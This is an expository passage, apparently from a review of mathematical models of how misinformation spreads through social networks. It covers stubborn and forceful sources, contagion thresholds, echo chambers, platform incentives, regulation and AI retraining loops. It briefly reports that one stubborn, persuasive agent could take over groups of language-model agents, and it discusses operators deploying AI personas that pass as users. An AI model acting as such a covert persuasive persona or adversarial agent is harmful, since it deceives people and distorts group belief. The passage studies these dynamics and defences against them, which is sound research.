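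When people average their contacts' opinions, Priya can block learning if everyone gives her a little attention. Among Bayesian learners with strong enough hints, she could do so only if a steady share of them heard from her alone.

The assumption that people's errors are independent is a strong one for false content. Suppose that 10% of the people on a ring see the same convincing fake video, which moves each of their opinions from 0 to 1. Their errors point the same way, so they don't cancel out, and the shared opinion ends up at 0.1 however large the ring is. Even a crowd that is wise in Golub and Jackson's sense therefore can't correct a campaign that misleads many people in the same direction.

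### Sources that never update

The person with the false opinion in the star and the ring gradually gave it up, but a stubborn source never changes its opinion. Some people behave this way, and an operator can easily make an AI persona do the same. *Granular DeGroot dynamics* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the known result that in any finite connected network, a single stubborn source eventually brings everyone else round to its opinion.

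To see why, suppose that opinions settled with some people still disagreeing with the source. The person furthest from the source's opinion would have to match the average of their contacts' opinions, so those contacts would all have to be equally far from it. The same would apply to their contacts, and so on along the chain to the source, which would then have to be just as far from its own opinion, and that is impossible.

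With one stubborn source, network structure therefore affects only how quickly everyone else's opinion approaches the source's. If the source is at the centre of the 101-person star, the remaining gap halves every round. If it is at the edge, halving the gap takes about 208 rounds. On the ring, it takes about 2,150 rounds in the long run, because the opinion has to spread from person to person, even though a one-off opinion has slightly more influence there than at the edge of the star. If a round is a day, 2,150 rounds is almost six years, much longer than people stay interested in most stories.

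If stubborn sources disagree, the group doesn't reach a consensus. Amir and colleagues describe earlier work that connects the outcome to a random walk. The walk starts at one person, repeatedly moves to a contact chosen at random according to the weights, and stops when it reaches a stubborn source. The starting person's final opinion is the average of the sources' opinions, each weighted by the chance that the walk stops at that source.

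Suppose that Maya at the hospital always says a story is false, Sam at the football club always says it is true, and Priya is off the air. Noor settles at 1/7, Omar at 2/7, Rosa at 5/7 and Tariq at 6/7. The hospital and the club disagree permanently, even though these four people keep compromising with their contacts. If Rosa is the stubborn believer instead of Sam, Noor rises to 0.2, Omar rises to 0.4, and Sam and Tariq both go to 1. The average opinion of the four people who still update rises from 0.5 to 0.65 because the stubborn believer is now at the bridge between the groups.

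The number of sources also matters, but its effect depends on who listens to them. If one stubborn fact-checker and k stubborn false personas are at the edge of the star, everyone else settles at k / (k + 1), which is 75% with three personas. If the fact-checker is at the centre instead, the personas have no effect, because nobody else listens to them.

### What outside evidence changes

So far, people have heard only from each other, but on many questions they also keep receiving evidence from the world. Suppose that everyone gives weight λ to other people and 1 − λ to a steady stream of true evidence, which says 0. A share b of the weight on other people goes to a stubborn false source, which says 1. Everyone's belief x then settles where x = λ[b + (1 − b)x], which gives

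x = λb / (1 − λ(1 − b)).

If λ is 1, people ignore the evidence and end up fully believing the falsehood, however small b is. With b = 0.02, belief in the falsehood settles at about 15% if λ is 0.9 and at 2% if λ is 0.5. The common claim that a small seed of false content can move a whole group is therefore true only if λ is close to 1.

The denominator equals (1 − λ) + λb, so x is the weight on the false source divided by the combined weight on the false source and the evidence. The weight people give to each other cancels out. At λ = 0.9, the false source gets 1.8% of the weight and the evidence gets 10%. Halving the weight on evidence raises belief in the falsehood from 15% to 28%, and doubling b raises it to 26%. An operator would therefore gain about as much by halving the weight people give to what they can check for themselves as by doubling its share of their attention. Convincing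 fakes might both weaken people's trust in evidence and draw more of their attention.

The formula assumes that everyone listens to the false source equally. The table below uses the same 101 people as before, arranged in a star or a ring, where only the source's own contacts hear it directly. In the last two columns, people give weight λ to the usual equal average and 1 − λ to true evidence.

| Position of the false opinion | One-off opinion: everyone's final belief | Stubborn source, no evidence: rounds to halve the remaining gap | Stubborn source, λ = 0.9: others' average final belief | Stubborn source, λ = 0.5: others' average final belief |
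|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the star | 34% | 1 | 82% | 33% |
| Edge of the star | 0.7% | 208 | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Ring | 1.0% | 2,150 | 2.6% | 0.5% |

Without evidence, belief in a stubborn source's claim reaches 100% in every row. With evidence, how far the claim spreads depends on the source's position. On the ring at λ = 0.9, belief settles at 57% in the source's two neighbours, then falls by a little over two-fifths with each further step, reaching 0.3% ten steps away. *Using Gaussian Mixtures to Model Evolving Multi-Modal Beliefs Across Social Media* (2025) proposes using a stubborn account's pull to measure how central its position is.

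A related rule, named after Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, ties people to their own first opinion instead of to fresh evidence. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, write it as

b_i(t + 1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i)[α_i b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) Σ_j w_ij b_j(t)],

where b_i is person i's current belief, s_i is their first one, γ_i is their attachment to it, α_i is their reluctance to change from one round to the next, and w_ij is the weight they give to contact j. Abedini and colleagues found that this rule closely matches how groups of language-model agents change their answers. In those groups, a single stubborn and persuasive agent could take over. Adding honest agents, making them more attached to their first beliefs, or reducing their trust in possible attackers all helped. But strong attachment also makes it harder for a group to agree, and it protects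 a mistaken first impression as well as a correct one.

Real evidence is also often ambiguous. Fernandes (2023), in *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks*, models people who average their friends' opinions while a stream of public signals tells them how effective a vaccine is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some signals are ambiguous, and people have to decide whether to count them as favourable or unfavourable. Suppose that the true value is 0.6 and 30% of signals are ambiguous. If people always count these in favour of the side they already lean toward, they end up at either 0.72 or 0.42. Even if they toss a coin, they end up at 0.57. Talking to friends doesn't remove the error, because the friends have the same problem with the same signals. (Azzimonti and Fernandes have added bots to a model of this kind and calibrated it to Twitter.)

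A low λ protects people only if they can interpret the evidence correctly, and it is easier to tell whether a bridge is flooded than whether a vaccination caused a death.

### Forceful people who sometimes listen

Few human sources are completely stubborn. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi (2009), in *Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks*, study people who influence others much more than others influence them. (This is a separate model from the Bayesian one by Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues.)

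In this model, people meet in pairs at random. When one person seeks out a contact, both may move to the midpoint of their opinions, neither may change, or the contact may be forceful. In the forceful case, only the first person moves, keeping a weight ε of at most 1/2 on their own opinion and putting the rest on the contact's. At ε = 1/2, the first person moves to the midpoint, as in an ordinary conversation, and can't tell that the contact hasn't moved. This would fairly describe talking to an AI persona that passes for an ordinary user.

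In this model, even forceful people are assumed to occasionally take in someone else's opinion, and under that assumption the whole group provably reaches a shared opinion. Which opinion they reach depends partly on who happens to meet whom and when, but each person has an expected influence weight. The truth in this model is the plain average of everyone's starting opinions, so ideally each of the n people would have a weight of 1/n. Any weight above that is excess influence.

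Acemoglu and colleagues show that the excess influences, squared, summed and square-rooted, come to at most

[1 / (1 − λ₂)] × [Σ p_ij α_ij / n].

Here p_ij is the chance that i picks j when seeking someone out, and α_ij is the chance that j then acts forcefully. The second factor is therefore the average amount of forceful influence per person. λ₂, which is unrelated to the λ above, is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes ordinary meetings. The spectral gap, 1 − λ₂, is large when opinions mix quickly and small when the network splits into weakly linked groups.

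Fast mixing limits the influence of forceful people because the few opinions they take in already reflect the whole population, which moderates their views before those views have spread far. In a network of separate clusters, they mostly hear their own opinions repeated by people they have already influenced.

Expander graphs are networks that stay well mixed however large they grow. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that misinformation vanishes on them as the population grows, provided that the number of forceful people and the influence of each stay fixed. The bound alone doesn't quite prove this, because each meeting changes at most two people out of n, so in any network the gap per meeting can't exceed 1/(n − 1) and shrinks as fast as the average influence does. But the paper also gives an exact formula for excess influence, which supports the conclusion at least for a single forceful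 link.

The effect doesn't vanish where groups are weakly linked. The paper's own example has the same structure as the hospital and the football club, with two groups of three and one link between them. Suppose that in half the meetings where Rosa seeks out Omar, she adopts his opinion almost completely and he keeps his own. Each person at the hospital then has an expected influence weight of 20.8%, and each person at the club has 12.5%. Maya and Noor gain as much as Omar, even though they never speak to Rosa, because their opinions blend with his before reaching her. The hospital's total is 62.5%, and by the paper's formula it would still be 62.5% if each group had three million members.

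If the forceful link is inside the hospital instead, from Noor to Maya, Noor's share is 19.7%, Maya's is 13.7% and everyone else's stays at 16.7%. The spectral gap is the same in both cases because it describes the whole network, not where the forceful person is. A small gap therefore shows that a network is vulnerable to a forceful person in the right place, but not whether it has one.

A forceful person's influence depends heavily on how much they listen to others. When Priya got 10% of everyone's attention and gave back 50% of hers, her influence weight was 17%. If she gives back only 1%, it is 91%, and if she gives back nothing, it is 100%. Politicians and journalists presumably listen a little, but an operator can build a persona that never does. The expander result does not protect against such a persona, and good mixing usually brings everyone to its opinion sooner. If several such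 sources disagree, opinions in this model never settle.

### Rounding stops a lone source

A small change to the averaging rule removes much of a stubborn source's power. In granular DeGroot averaging, people can hold only opinions that are multiples of 1/m, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on for m = 10. Amir and colleagues define each update in three steps:

1. Round each contact's opinion to the nearest multiple of 1/m.
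2. Average the rounded opinions.
3. Round the average to the nearest multiple of 1/m, and adopt the result.

If two multiples are equally near, people choose the one closer to their current opinion.

Suppose people are on a large square grid, each with four contacts, and everyone starts at 0 except one stubborn source at 1. With m = 10, a contact of the source first sees an average of 0.25 and moves to 0.2. After a few rounds, opinions stop changing, with the source's four contacts at 0.3, the eight people two steps away at 0.1, and everyone else at 0. Under ordinary averaging, everyone on any finite grid would eventually reach 1. Rounding prevents this because people ignore any influence too small to move them a full step.

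Amir and colleagues prove that a stubborn source affects only people within a certain distance, and that those beyond it very probably end up close to the truth. At m = 1, people follow the majority of their contacts. A larger m means finer steps, which make the crowd more accurate but also let the source affect people further away.

The rounding in granular averaging also removes any error smaller than 1/(2m) in how people perceive each other's opinions. Under ordinary averaging, if everyone slightly overestimates their contacts' opinions, opinions drift upward without limit, much like the drift that Frick and colleagues found among Bayesian learners. An earlier version of the work, *Robust Naive Learning in Social Networks* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2021), describes a different rule that gives similar protection. People keep their previous opinion unless their contacts' average is more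 than ε away from it, and then move only as far as they must to be within ε.

People plausibly hold opinions in coarse steps, since few could tell a 61% belief from a 62% one. But the theorems also place conditions on the network that real platforms don't meet. They require a limit on how many contacts anyone has, which rules out large hubs. They also require the number of people within r steps of anyone to grow fairly slowly with r, as it does on a grid. In a small-world network, that number rises sharply after a few steps, so a source whose influence extends only three or four steps may still reach nearly everyone.

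The guarantee also holds only for a bounded number of stubborn sources. If two of a person's four contacts on the grid are personas with opinion 1, the average that person sees is at least 0.5, and rounding doesn't help. Granular averaging is therefore a better defence against a single stubborn person than against an operator with thousands of accounts.

### When people pass on claims instead of opinions

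People on a platform usually either repeat a claim or don't, without saying how sure they are of it. Macault (2022), in *Stochastic Consensus and the Shadow of Doubt*, models this with a random version of DeGroot averaging. Each person has an urn that starts with one ball, white if their first information was right and black if it was wrong. In every round, they draw a ball at random, show it to their contacts and put it back. They then add a ball of the matching colour for each draw they saw. Their belief is the share of each colour in their urn.

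Everyone's urn ends up with the same mix, as under ordinary averaging, but nobody can predict that mix from the starting opinions. Macault proves that if each person has some chance of starting right and some of starting wrong, the shared belief has a positive chance of ending up in any range between 0 and 1, however narrow. A group that starts mostly right can therefore become almost certain of a falsehood by bad luck, even if nobody tries to deceive it.

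That is very unlikely, though. In Macault's simulations of 100 people with ten contacts each, the shared belief in the falsehood on average equaled the share of people expected to start out misinformed. The results closely fitted a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for random proportions). With 30% misinformed at the start, the fitted curve has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so the group will usually end up between 19% and 42%. A bell curve fitted less well, and no one has yet proved that the distribution is a beta.

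The luck comes mostly from the early rounds. Each person's urn keeps filling up, so a ball added in round 2 changes the mix far more than one added in round 200. For the same reason, a stubborn source moves people more and more slowly. Macault doesn't include such a source, but if everyone gives one a share b of their attention, the expected gap between their belief and its message shrinks roughly as t^(−b), where t is the number of rounds. At b = 0.02, their expected belief has moved only about 13% of the way after 1,000 rounds, and moving halfway would take about 10^15 rounds. Under ordinary averaging with the same b and no outside evidence, moving halfway takes 34 rounds.

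The two models differ in how much people remember. Under DeGroot averaging, people replace their opinion in every round, so what they originally knew soon survives only in what their contacts say. In the urn model, old evidence keeps its full weight. Real people are somewhere in between. *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026) models part of that range, with people who hold yes-or-no opinions and remember only a limited stretch of what each contact has said. It gives the exact conditions under which a bot of a given strength and position changes long-run beliefs, and under which several bots cancel each other out.

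## Models of who passes a story on

People in the urn model repeat claims to their contacts, but they never decide whether a claim is worth repeating. Contagion models represent that decision, but most of them leave out belief. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews models of belief and excludes social contagion as a distinct field, although both rest on social influence. In these contagion models, a person has either shared a story or not, whatever they believe, so the models predict sharing cascades and how many people a story reaches, but not whether those people come to believe it.

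### When one contact is enough

In simple contagion, each exposure to a story has its own chance of leading a person to share it. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people who share a story because one particular person shared it. If R is the same at every step, one post leads to R reshares, those lead to R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, the average cascade, counting the original post, contains

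1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

posts. That is 2 posts at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 20 at R = 0.95.

An operator who uses AI to produce twice as many fakes gets twice as many shares. If R, the average number of new shares each share leads to, is already 0.9, making each fake about 6% more shareable also doubles total shares, because it raises R to 0.95. If R is 0.2, the same improvement increases total shares by little more than 1%. When R is above 1, a story can keep spreading until few new people are left to reach, but on a random graph at R = 1.5, about 42% of stories die out early.

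R depends on both the story and the network. Transmissibility, T, is the chance that one person's share leads a given contact to share too. It includes the chance that the feed shows the post to that contact, so a platform can lower T by ranking the post down. The network matters because a story tends to arrive at well-connected people. Someone with 100 links is ten times as likely to be at the end of a given link as someone with 10. They can then pass the story along all their links except the one it came by. If ⟨k⟩ is the average number of links and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square, this gives

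R = T × (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩) / ⟨k⟩,

and a story can take off when the result exceeds 1. *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, by the physicist Mark Newman, treats each link as open with probability T and asks when the open links connect a large part of the network.

On a random graph with an average of 10 links per person, ⟨k²⟩ is 110, so a story can take off once T exceeds 0.1. A hub-heavy network can have the same average but a ⟨k²⟩ of 1,000, for example if 1% of people have 308 links and everyone else has 7. This lowers the threshold to about 0.01. A story with T = 0.05 averages two posts on the random graph. On the hub-heavy network, it takes off about one time in eight if an ordinary person starts it and almost always if a hub does. When it takes off, about 13.5% of people share it.

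In a scale-free network with γ below 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, so the threshold approaches zero. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) describes such networks as extremely vulnerable. A power law alone doesn't guarantee a threshold near zero. *Random graphs as models of networks* gives a threshold of 0.363 for a network with γ = 3.2, in which most people have only one link.

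The formula assumes that links run both ways. On a platform with one-way follows, a hub helps spread other people's stories only if it also follows people, which the radio presenter Priya doesn't do.

*Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks* shows that when people stay infectious for different lengths of time, Newman's method still gives the right threshold and the right average size for small outbreaks, but can give the wrong probability of a large one. Posts also stay visible for different lengths of time, so when the method is applied to them, its threshold is likely to be more reliable than its estimate of the chance that a post spreads widely.

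Clustering has mixed effects on simple contagion. If Maya shares a story in a clustered network, Noor and Omar both see it, and Omar's reshare mostly reaches people who have already seen it. But his reshare also gives Noor a second chance to share the story. *Properties of highly clustered networks* finds that clustering lowers the outbreak threshold and reduces the total number of people an outbreak reaches.

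In *Echo chambers and information transmission biases in homophilic and heterophilic networks*, Diaz-Diaz, San Miguel and Meloni (2022) simulated hub-heavy networks of 1,000 people, a fifth of them in a minority group. Homophily barely changed the chance of a story getting from one group to the other until no links between the groups remained, because a simple contagion needs only one link to cross.

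### When people wait for a second source

In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) argue that people often want to hear from more than one source before they act. They call a contagion complex if it needs at least two sources, so repeated exposure to one source is not enough. If each exposure to a simple contagion independently has a 10% chance of success, ten posts by the same friend have a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ chance, or about 65%. For a complex contagion, the chance is zero until a second friend also posts.

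People may wait until several others have told a bizarre story before passing it on, because it then seems less like one person's invention. They may also wait because joining in is worthwhile only once others have joined, because they fear looking odd, or because excitement builds in a crowd. Centola and Macy class urban legends as complex contagions and a catchy rumour that people repeat on first hearing as a simple one, so false stories can be of either kind.

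Links work differently in the town if everyone needs two contacts to share a story before they do. With Priya left out of the example, Omar shares the story once Maya and Noor have, but Rosa at the football club hears it only from Omar and doesn't pass it on. A simple contagion could have spread across that link. If Noor and Rosa are also linked, Rosa shares the story, but Sam and Tariq don't, because each still has only one contact who has shared it. If Omar and Sam follow each other too, Sam hears it from Omar and Rosa, and Tariq then hears it from Rosa and Sam. Centola and Macy call such a set of links a wide bridge.

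Moving a link from a neighbour to a distant stranger therefore hinders a complex contagion, because it removes local reinforcement and gives the stranger only one source. Centola, Macy and Eguíluz, in *Cascade Dynamics of Multiplex Propagation*, found that random long links slow such contagions. In Centola and Macy's simulations on a small-world ring, the more sources people needed, the fewer random links it took to stop the spread. *Complex Contagions* (2017), a review of the following decade of research, concludes that too much clustering slows simple contagions, while too little can prevent complex ones.

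This conclusion depends on people sticking strictly to their thresholds. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long links speed up even threshold contagions if people sometimes act on less support than usual. A few people doing so can start the story in distant places, where local reinforcement then spreads it. *Complex contagions* (2022) also points out that groups on Facebook can form bridges that are both wide and long-distance.

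### When the share of contacts matters

Someone with 300 contacts may care less about two of them than someone with five does. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, therefore has people act once a given fraction of their contacts have acted. If the threshold is 20%, a person with five contacts or fewer will follow a single one, and Watts calls such people vulnerable. A story from one account can spread widely only if vulnerable people form a large connected group. For a large random network, the condition is

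Σ k(k − 1) ρ_k p_k > z,

where p_k is the share of people with k contacts, ρ_k is the share of those people who are vulnerable, and z is the average number of contacts.

Replacing ρ_k with a constant T turns this into the threshold for simple contagion. Hubs contribute the most to the sum in simple contagion, but with a 20% adoption threshold they contribute nothing, because a person with 300 contacts passes a story on only after 60 of them have.

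Adding links to a network helps such a story spread at first, but too many links stop it. On a random graph where people pass on a story once 20% of their contacts have, a story from one account can spread widely if people average between just over 1 and about 5.8 contacts. Below that range the network is too fragmented, and above it too few people will pass on a story that only one of their contacts has shared. At an average of 10 contacts, the threshold must be 12.5% or lower for the story to spread widely. Watts found that large cascades near the upper limit are rare but involve almost everyone, which makes them hard to predict.

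*Clustering determines the dynamics of complex contagions in multiplex networks* (2016) finds that clustering makes large cascades less likely when people have few contacts and more likely when they have many.

Watts also found that a network becomes less vulnerable when the number of contacts varies more from person to person, but that wider variation in thresholds makes it more vulnerable. The finding about contacts has exceptions. In the hub-heavy network above, everyone except the hubs has 7 contacts, so a story can spread at a threshold of 14%, which is too high for the random graph with the same average number of contacts. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) argues that having many easily persuaded people isn't enough for a story to spread widely if the network doesn't connect them well.

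The results so far are for a story that starts from one account. *Contagion on complex networks with persuasion* notes that large cascades happen at any threshold if enough accounts start the story. On a random graph with 10 contacts per person and a 20% threshold, one account can't start a large cascade, but if about 1.7% of accounts, scattered at random, post the story at once, it reaches nearly everyone. An operator with many personas could therefore spread a story that no single account could, if real people follow those personas as much as they follow each other.

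### Echo chambers as a starting point

If reinforcement helps a story spread, a close-knit group may help it get started. In *Echo chambers and viral misinformation*, Törnberg (2018) simulates networks of 100 people in which each person has eight contacts on average and 20 people form a cluster. People share a story once more than a set fraction of their contacts have shared it. Törnberg makes the cluster more closed by replacing some of its links to outsiders with links between members, then starts the story with one member and all of that member's contacts. A cascade counts as global if more than half of the network shares the story, so it must spread beyond the cluster.

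At a threshold of 27%, a story goes global about 65% of the time if the cluster is no more closed than the rest of the network, and over 85% of the time if 60% of the cluster's outside links have moved inside. The story first fills the cluster, then spreads through the remaining outside links. Once more than about 70% of the outside links have moved inside, the success rate drops quickly because too few links lead out.

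The cluster helps the story spread even if its members are no more gullible than anyone else. If they are easier to persuade, it usually helps more, and a more open cluster works best because the story needs less reinforcement inside it. Törnberg repeated the simulations on 7,400 networks generated from politicians' retweets, and the story again spread best when the cluster was moderately closed.

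The set-up makes it much easier for the story to spread, since about nine of the 100 people have shared it at the start. The story also always starts inside the cluster. Törnberg cites a proof by Easley and Kleinberg that, under certain conditions, clusters obstruct cascades that begin outside them. An echo chamber may therefore help stories that start inside it to spread while blocking those from outside, including corrections.

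Diaz-Diaz and colleagues produced that kind of asymmetry by combining both types of contagion. People in the group where the story begins share it after a single exposure, while people in the other group wait until a certain fraction of their contacts have shared it. In homophilic networks, stories from the minority then almost never reached the majority, even though the groups were linked. Stories from the majority still reached the minority, because most hubs belonged to the majority and shared readily.

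### Sharing for approval

People in these models follow fixed rules. In *A Model of Online Misinformation* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2024), they instead choose whether to share, ignore or dislike an article based on what they stand to gain or lose. They gain from sharing true articles and lose from sharing false ones. They also gain from each reshare that follows and lose from each dislike. Disliking an article takes some effort but is rewarded if the article is false. Everyone can see how reliable this type of article is and which political side it favours, but not whether it is true. They use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely it is to be true, so an article that fits their politics seems more credible.

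In the paper's main example, half of the N users are right-wing and think it 75% likely that the right is correct about some question. The other half are left-wing and think it 25% likely. An article takes the right's side, and one in three articles of its type is true. True articles always support the correct side, and false ones support either side equally often. Right-wing users therefore give this article a 43% chance of being true, and left-wing users give it 20%. If π is the chance that a person gives it, sharing is worth

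(2π − 1) + (reshares − dislikes) / 2N.

If everyone is connected, the left-wing users dislike the article. Even if every right-wing user reshares it, the reshares and dislikes cancel out, leaving sharing worth −0.14 to a right-wing user, so nobody shares it. If the platform shows the article only to right-wing users, the reshares raise the value of sharing by 0.25, to about +0.11. All of them then share the article even though they think it is probably false, so a reshare doesn't show belief even in a model where users reason carefully.

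Homophily limits an article's audience, but it also removes the people who would object. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that homophily increases sharing of sufficiently unreliable articles, because the loss of scrutiny outweighs the smaller audience, and reduces sharing of sufficiently reliable ones. A platform that wants as many shares as possible therefore connects everyone when an article is reliable and splits users into two separate groups when it isn't. The more polarized the users or the more divisive the article, the more reliable the article has to be before the platform connects everyone.

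In Törnberg's model, the echo chamber helps a false story reach everyone else, whereas here the story spreads because it stays inside the echo chamber. This prediction assumes a platform that knows users' politics, chooses a separate network for each article and ignores whether the article is true. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this describes platforms before the public backlash over misinformation.

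### How regulation can backfire

The same model shows how platforms and users might respond to regulation. Suppose a regulator removes 40% of false articles before anyone sees them. This raises the share of articles that are true from 33% to 45%, and users know this. Left-wing users in the example raise their estimate that the right-wing article is true from 20% to 29%. If everyone else is sharing it, they now do better by sharing it than by objecting, so the platform shows it to everyone. Before, every false article reached half of the users. Now 60% of them reach all users, so false articles get more views in total. In this example, removing anywhere between a quarter and a half of false articles does more harm than removing none. Removing less than a quarter helps because the platform still keeps the two groups separate, and removing more than half helps because so few false articles are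 left.

Showing people where an article came from can fail in a similar way. Suppose seeing the source lets each user spot a false article with probability 3/16. The platform can show the article to one user, then a second, then everyone else. The others trust it because two people have already checked it, much as people in an informational cascade trust earlier choices. About 54% of users end up sharing a false article, compared with 50% without the policy, whereas removing 3/16 of false articles would have helped. When checks are strong enough, showing the source works better than removing the same proportion of false articles, because many people check each one. Labelling only some AI-generated images could also backfire, since people might trust the unlabelled ones more.

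A limit on the proportion of shares that go to misinformation can also backfire if it is too strict, because a platform may prefer to break it and risk a fine. A stricter limit therefore needs better audits and higher penalties. A cap on how far the algorithm separates political groups reduces the spread of unreliable articles only if the regulator sets it at a suitable level. For reliable articles, the regulator and the platform already want the same thing.

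### Errors that build up along the way

A story can also change as people pass it on. In *A Mathematical Framework for Misinformation Propagation in Complex Networks*, Sur, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025) model people who pass on everything but make small errors. They define misinformation as the gap between the true state of a network and what its members perceive, so nobody in the model has to post anything false.

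In Sur and colleagues' model, each of n people has a state, which is a number. News of it travels to everyone else by the shortest route, and each link adds or subtracts 1/(n − 1). The model measures how far people's beliefs about each other's states differ from the truth, averaged over everyone. If errors go either way equally often, they partly cancel. If 70% of them exaggerate, a message is off by an average of four links' worth of error after ten links, but only 1.2 after three. This bias makes people at the end of long routes consistently wrong rather than just unsure.

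Sur and colleagues compared four types of network with 5,000 people each. When people averaged fewer than about 40 contacts, scale-free networks had the least distortion, with random graphs close behind. Between about 40 and 260 contacts, small-world networks had the least, and above 260, scale-free networks did again. Lattices had the most distortion until about 700 contacts, above which they had less than random graphs and small-world networks. Typical users of a large platform are linked to a tiny fraction of its other users, so the results for fewer than 40 contacts are the most relevant, if they hold for networks of millions.

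The ranking also depends on how large an error has to be to count. In the paper's exact formula, any error counts, so a network in which everyone is directly linked to everyone else gets almost the worst possible score. The simulations group very small errors with the truth, and the same network gets almost the best score.

Hubs reduce distortion in this model because they shorten routes, which leaves fewer chances for error. Shorter routes also make simple contagion more dangerous, since a false original reaches more people in fewer steps. Sur and colleagues acknowledge that hubs speed up the spread of errors as well as information, but leave the contrast for future work. Their result applies best to claims that people retell in their own words. A reshared AI-generated video arrives unchanged however many people pass it on, so shorter routes don't make it more accurate.

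The table compares what each model predicts for a false story, or for accuracy in the case of transmission errors.

| Model | Network feature | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple contagion | Hubs | Help it take off | Stories easily reach hubs, which have many links to pass them on |
| Simple contagion | Clustering | Lowers the threshold but reduces the total reached | People get more chances to share, but many exposures repeat |
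| Simple contagion | Homophily | Has little effect until the groups separate | One link is enough to cross |
| Complex contagion, fixed number of sources | Clustering | Usually helps | Contacts who know each other reinforce the story |
| Complex contagion, fixed number of sources | Long links in place of local ones | Hinder it if thresholds are strict | A lone link supplies only one source |
| Complex contagion, fraction of contacts | Hubs | Usually hinder it | Hubs wait for many contacts to act |
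| Complex contagion, fraction of contacts | More links per person | Help at first, then hinder | Links join up the network, but each contact counts for less |
| Törnberg's echo chamber | A moderately closed cluster | Helps stories that start inside | The story gains support, and enough links still lead out |
| Strategic sharing | Homophily | Helps unreliable articles and hinders reliable ones | It removes objectors but shrinks the audience |
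| Transmission errors | Hubs and shortcuts | Usually reduce distortion | Shorter routes leave fewer chances for error |
| Transmission errors | Lattice | Increases distortion unless people have very many links | Long routes let errors build up |

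## Models in which an AI system learns from the network it informs

In the models so far, false stories come from people or from accounts that post like people. An AI system that answers questions can both inform the network and learn from it. People ask it about a story, discuss its answer and post their views, and its developer trains the next version on those posts. Posts that repeat an early mistake can then become training data that seems to confirm it.

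Two models from 2026 describe a loop in which an AI system learns from the network it informs. Both fix in advance how much people rely on AI and calculate what those people end up believing, so they don't measure how far AI output spreads.

### An AI system that averages opinions

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI system to DeGroot averaging. (This is separate from the three earlier models that Acemoglu co-wrote.) People start with opinions that are right on average but contain independent random errors. After a first round of ordinary averaging, two things happen in every round:

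1. People average their contacts' opinions and mix in the AI system's latest answer, a(t). Person i gives that answer a weight β_i, the adoption rate:

   p_i(t + 1) = (1 − β_i) Σ_j T_ij p_j(t) + β_i a(t).

2. The AI system keeps a share ρ of its old answer and takes the rest from people's current opinions. Person i's opinion has training weight w_i, and these weights add up to 1:

   a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) Σ_i w_i p_i(t).

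A group that posts more or attracts more engagement may get a larger training weight. A ρ close to 1 means slow retraining. The first answer, a(1), is the training-weighted average of the starting opinions.

People and the AI system end up with the same opinion. Since everyone starts equally well informed, the best opinion they could reach is the plain average of their starting opinions. The learning gap is the distance between that average and the opinion they do reach. The AI system helps if it makes the gap smaller than it would be without AI.

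### A run with two groups

Suppose 200 people start certain that a story is true and 100 start certain that it is false. The unweighted average belief that the story is true is 66.7%. People are h times as likely to be linked to a given member of their own group as to a given member of the other, so h measures homophily.

At h = 4, members of the larger group give 8/9 of their attention to their own group, and members of the smaller group give 2/3. Without AI, everyone ends up at 75%, because the larger group has two-thirds of the people but three-quarters of the influence. The learning gap is 8.3 percentage points.

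The next example adds an AI system with ρ = 0.5. Everyone gives it a weight of 10%, and its training weights match the sizes of the groups. Its first answer is 66.7%, which is correct. One round of conversation moves the larger group to 89% and the smaller one to 33%, which raises the average opinion to 70%. Retraining on those opinions raises the AI system's second answer to 68.5%, and everyone eventually settles at 72.8%. The AI system helps, but retraining makes its own answer less accurate.

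The table gives the learning gap in percentage points for different levels of homophily and training weights, with the same adoption rate and retraining speed throughout.

| Homophily, h | No AI | Larger group has 90% of training weight | Larger group has 67% | Larger group has 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 12.9 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 15.6 |

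Acemoglu and colleagues prove that AI always widens the gap, and that more homophily widens it further, when the larger group's share of the training is above r² / (r² + 1), where r is the ratio of the larger group's size to the smaller's. If the larger group is twice the size of the smaller, the cut-off is 80%.

Training that favours the smaller group has less predictable effects. When both groups rely on AI equally and not too heavily, giving the larger group less than half of the training weight helps only at intermediate levels of homophily. At h = 1.2, the AI system overcorrects because the groups already mix well and there is little to correct. At h = 50, the groups hardly talk to each other, so the AI system becomes the main link between them and its own bias largely determines the outcome. As h grows without limit, the final opinion in this example approaches the larger group's share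 of the training weight, which is 40% in the last column.

Training in proportion to group size helps in every row, and it always does when both groups rely on AI equally. But it does harm if only the smaller group uses the AI system. At h = 50, everyone ends up at 90%, compared with 79.5% without AI. The AI system brings the larger group's opinion to the smaller group, while the larger group receives nothing from the AI system.

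### The threshold in retraining speed

A developer is unlikely to know exactly how people are linked or how much each group relies on AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that help under every combination of adoption rates and at every level of homophily within a range. They prove that some range of training weights passes this test when ρ is above a threshold, and that none does when ρ is below it. The threshold is at least 0.5. Their proof requires strong homophily. For groups of 200 and 100, the range of h must start above 4 and end above 40.

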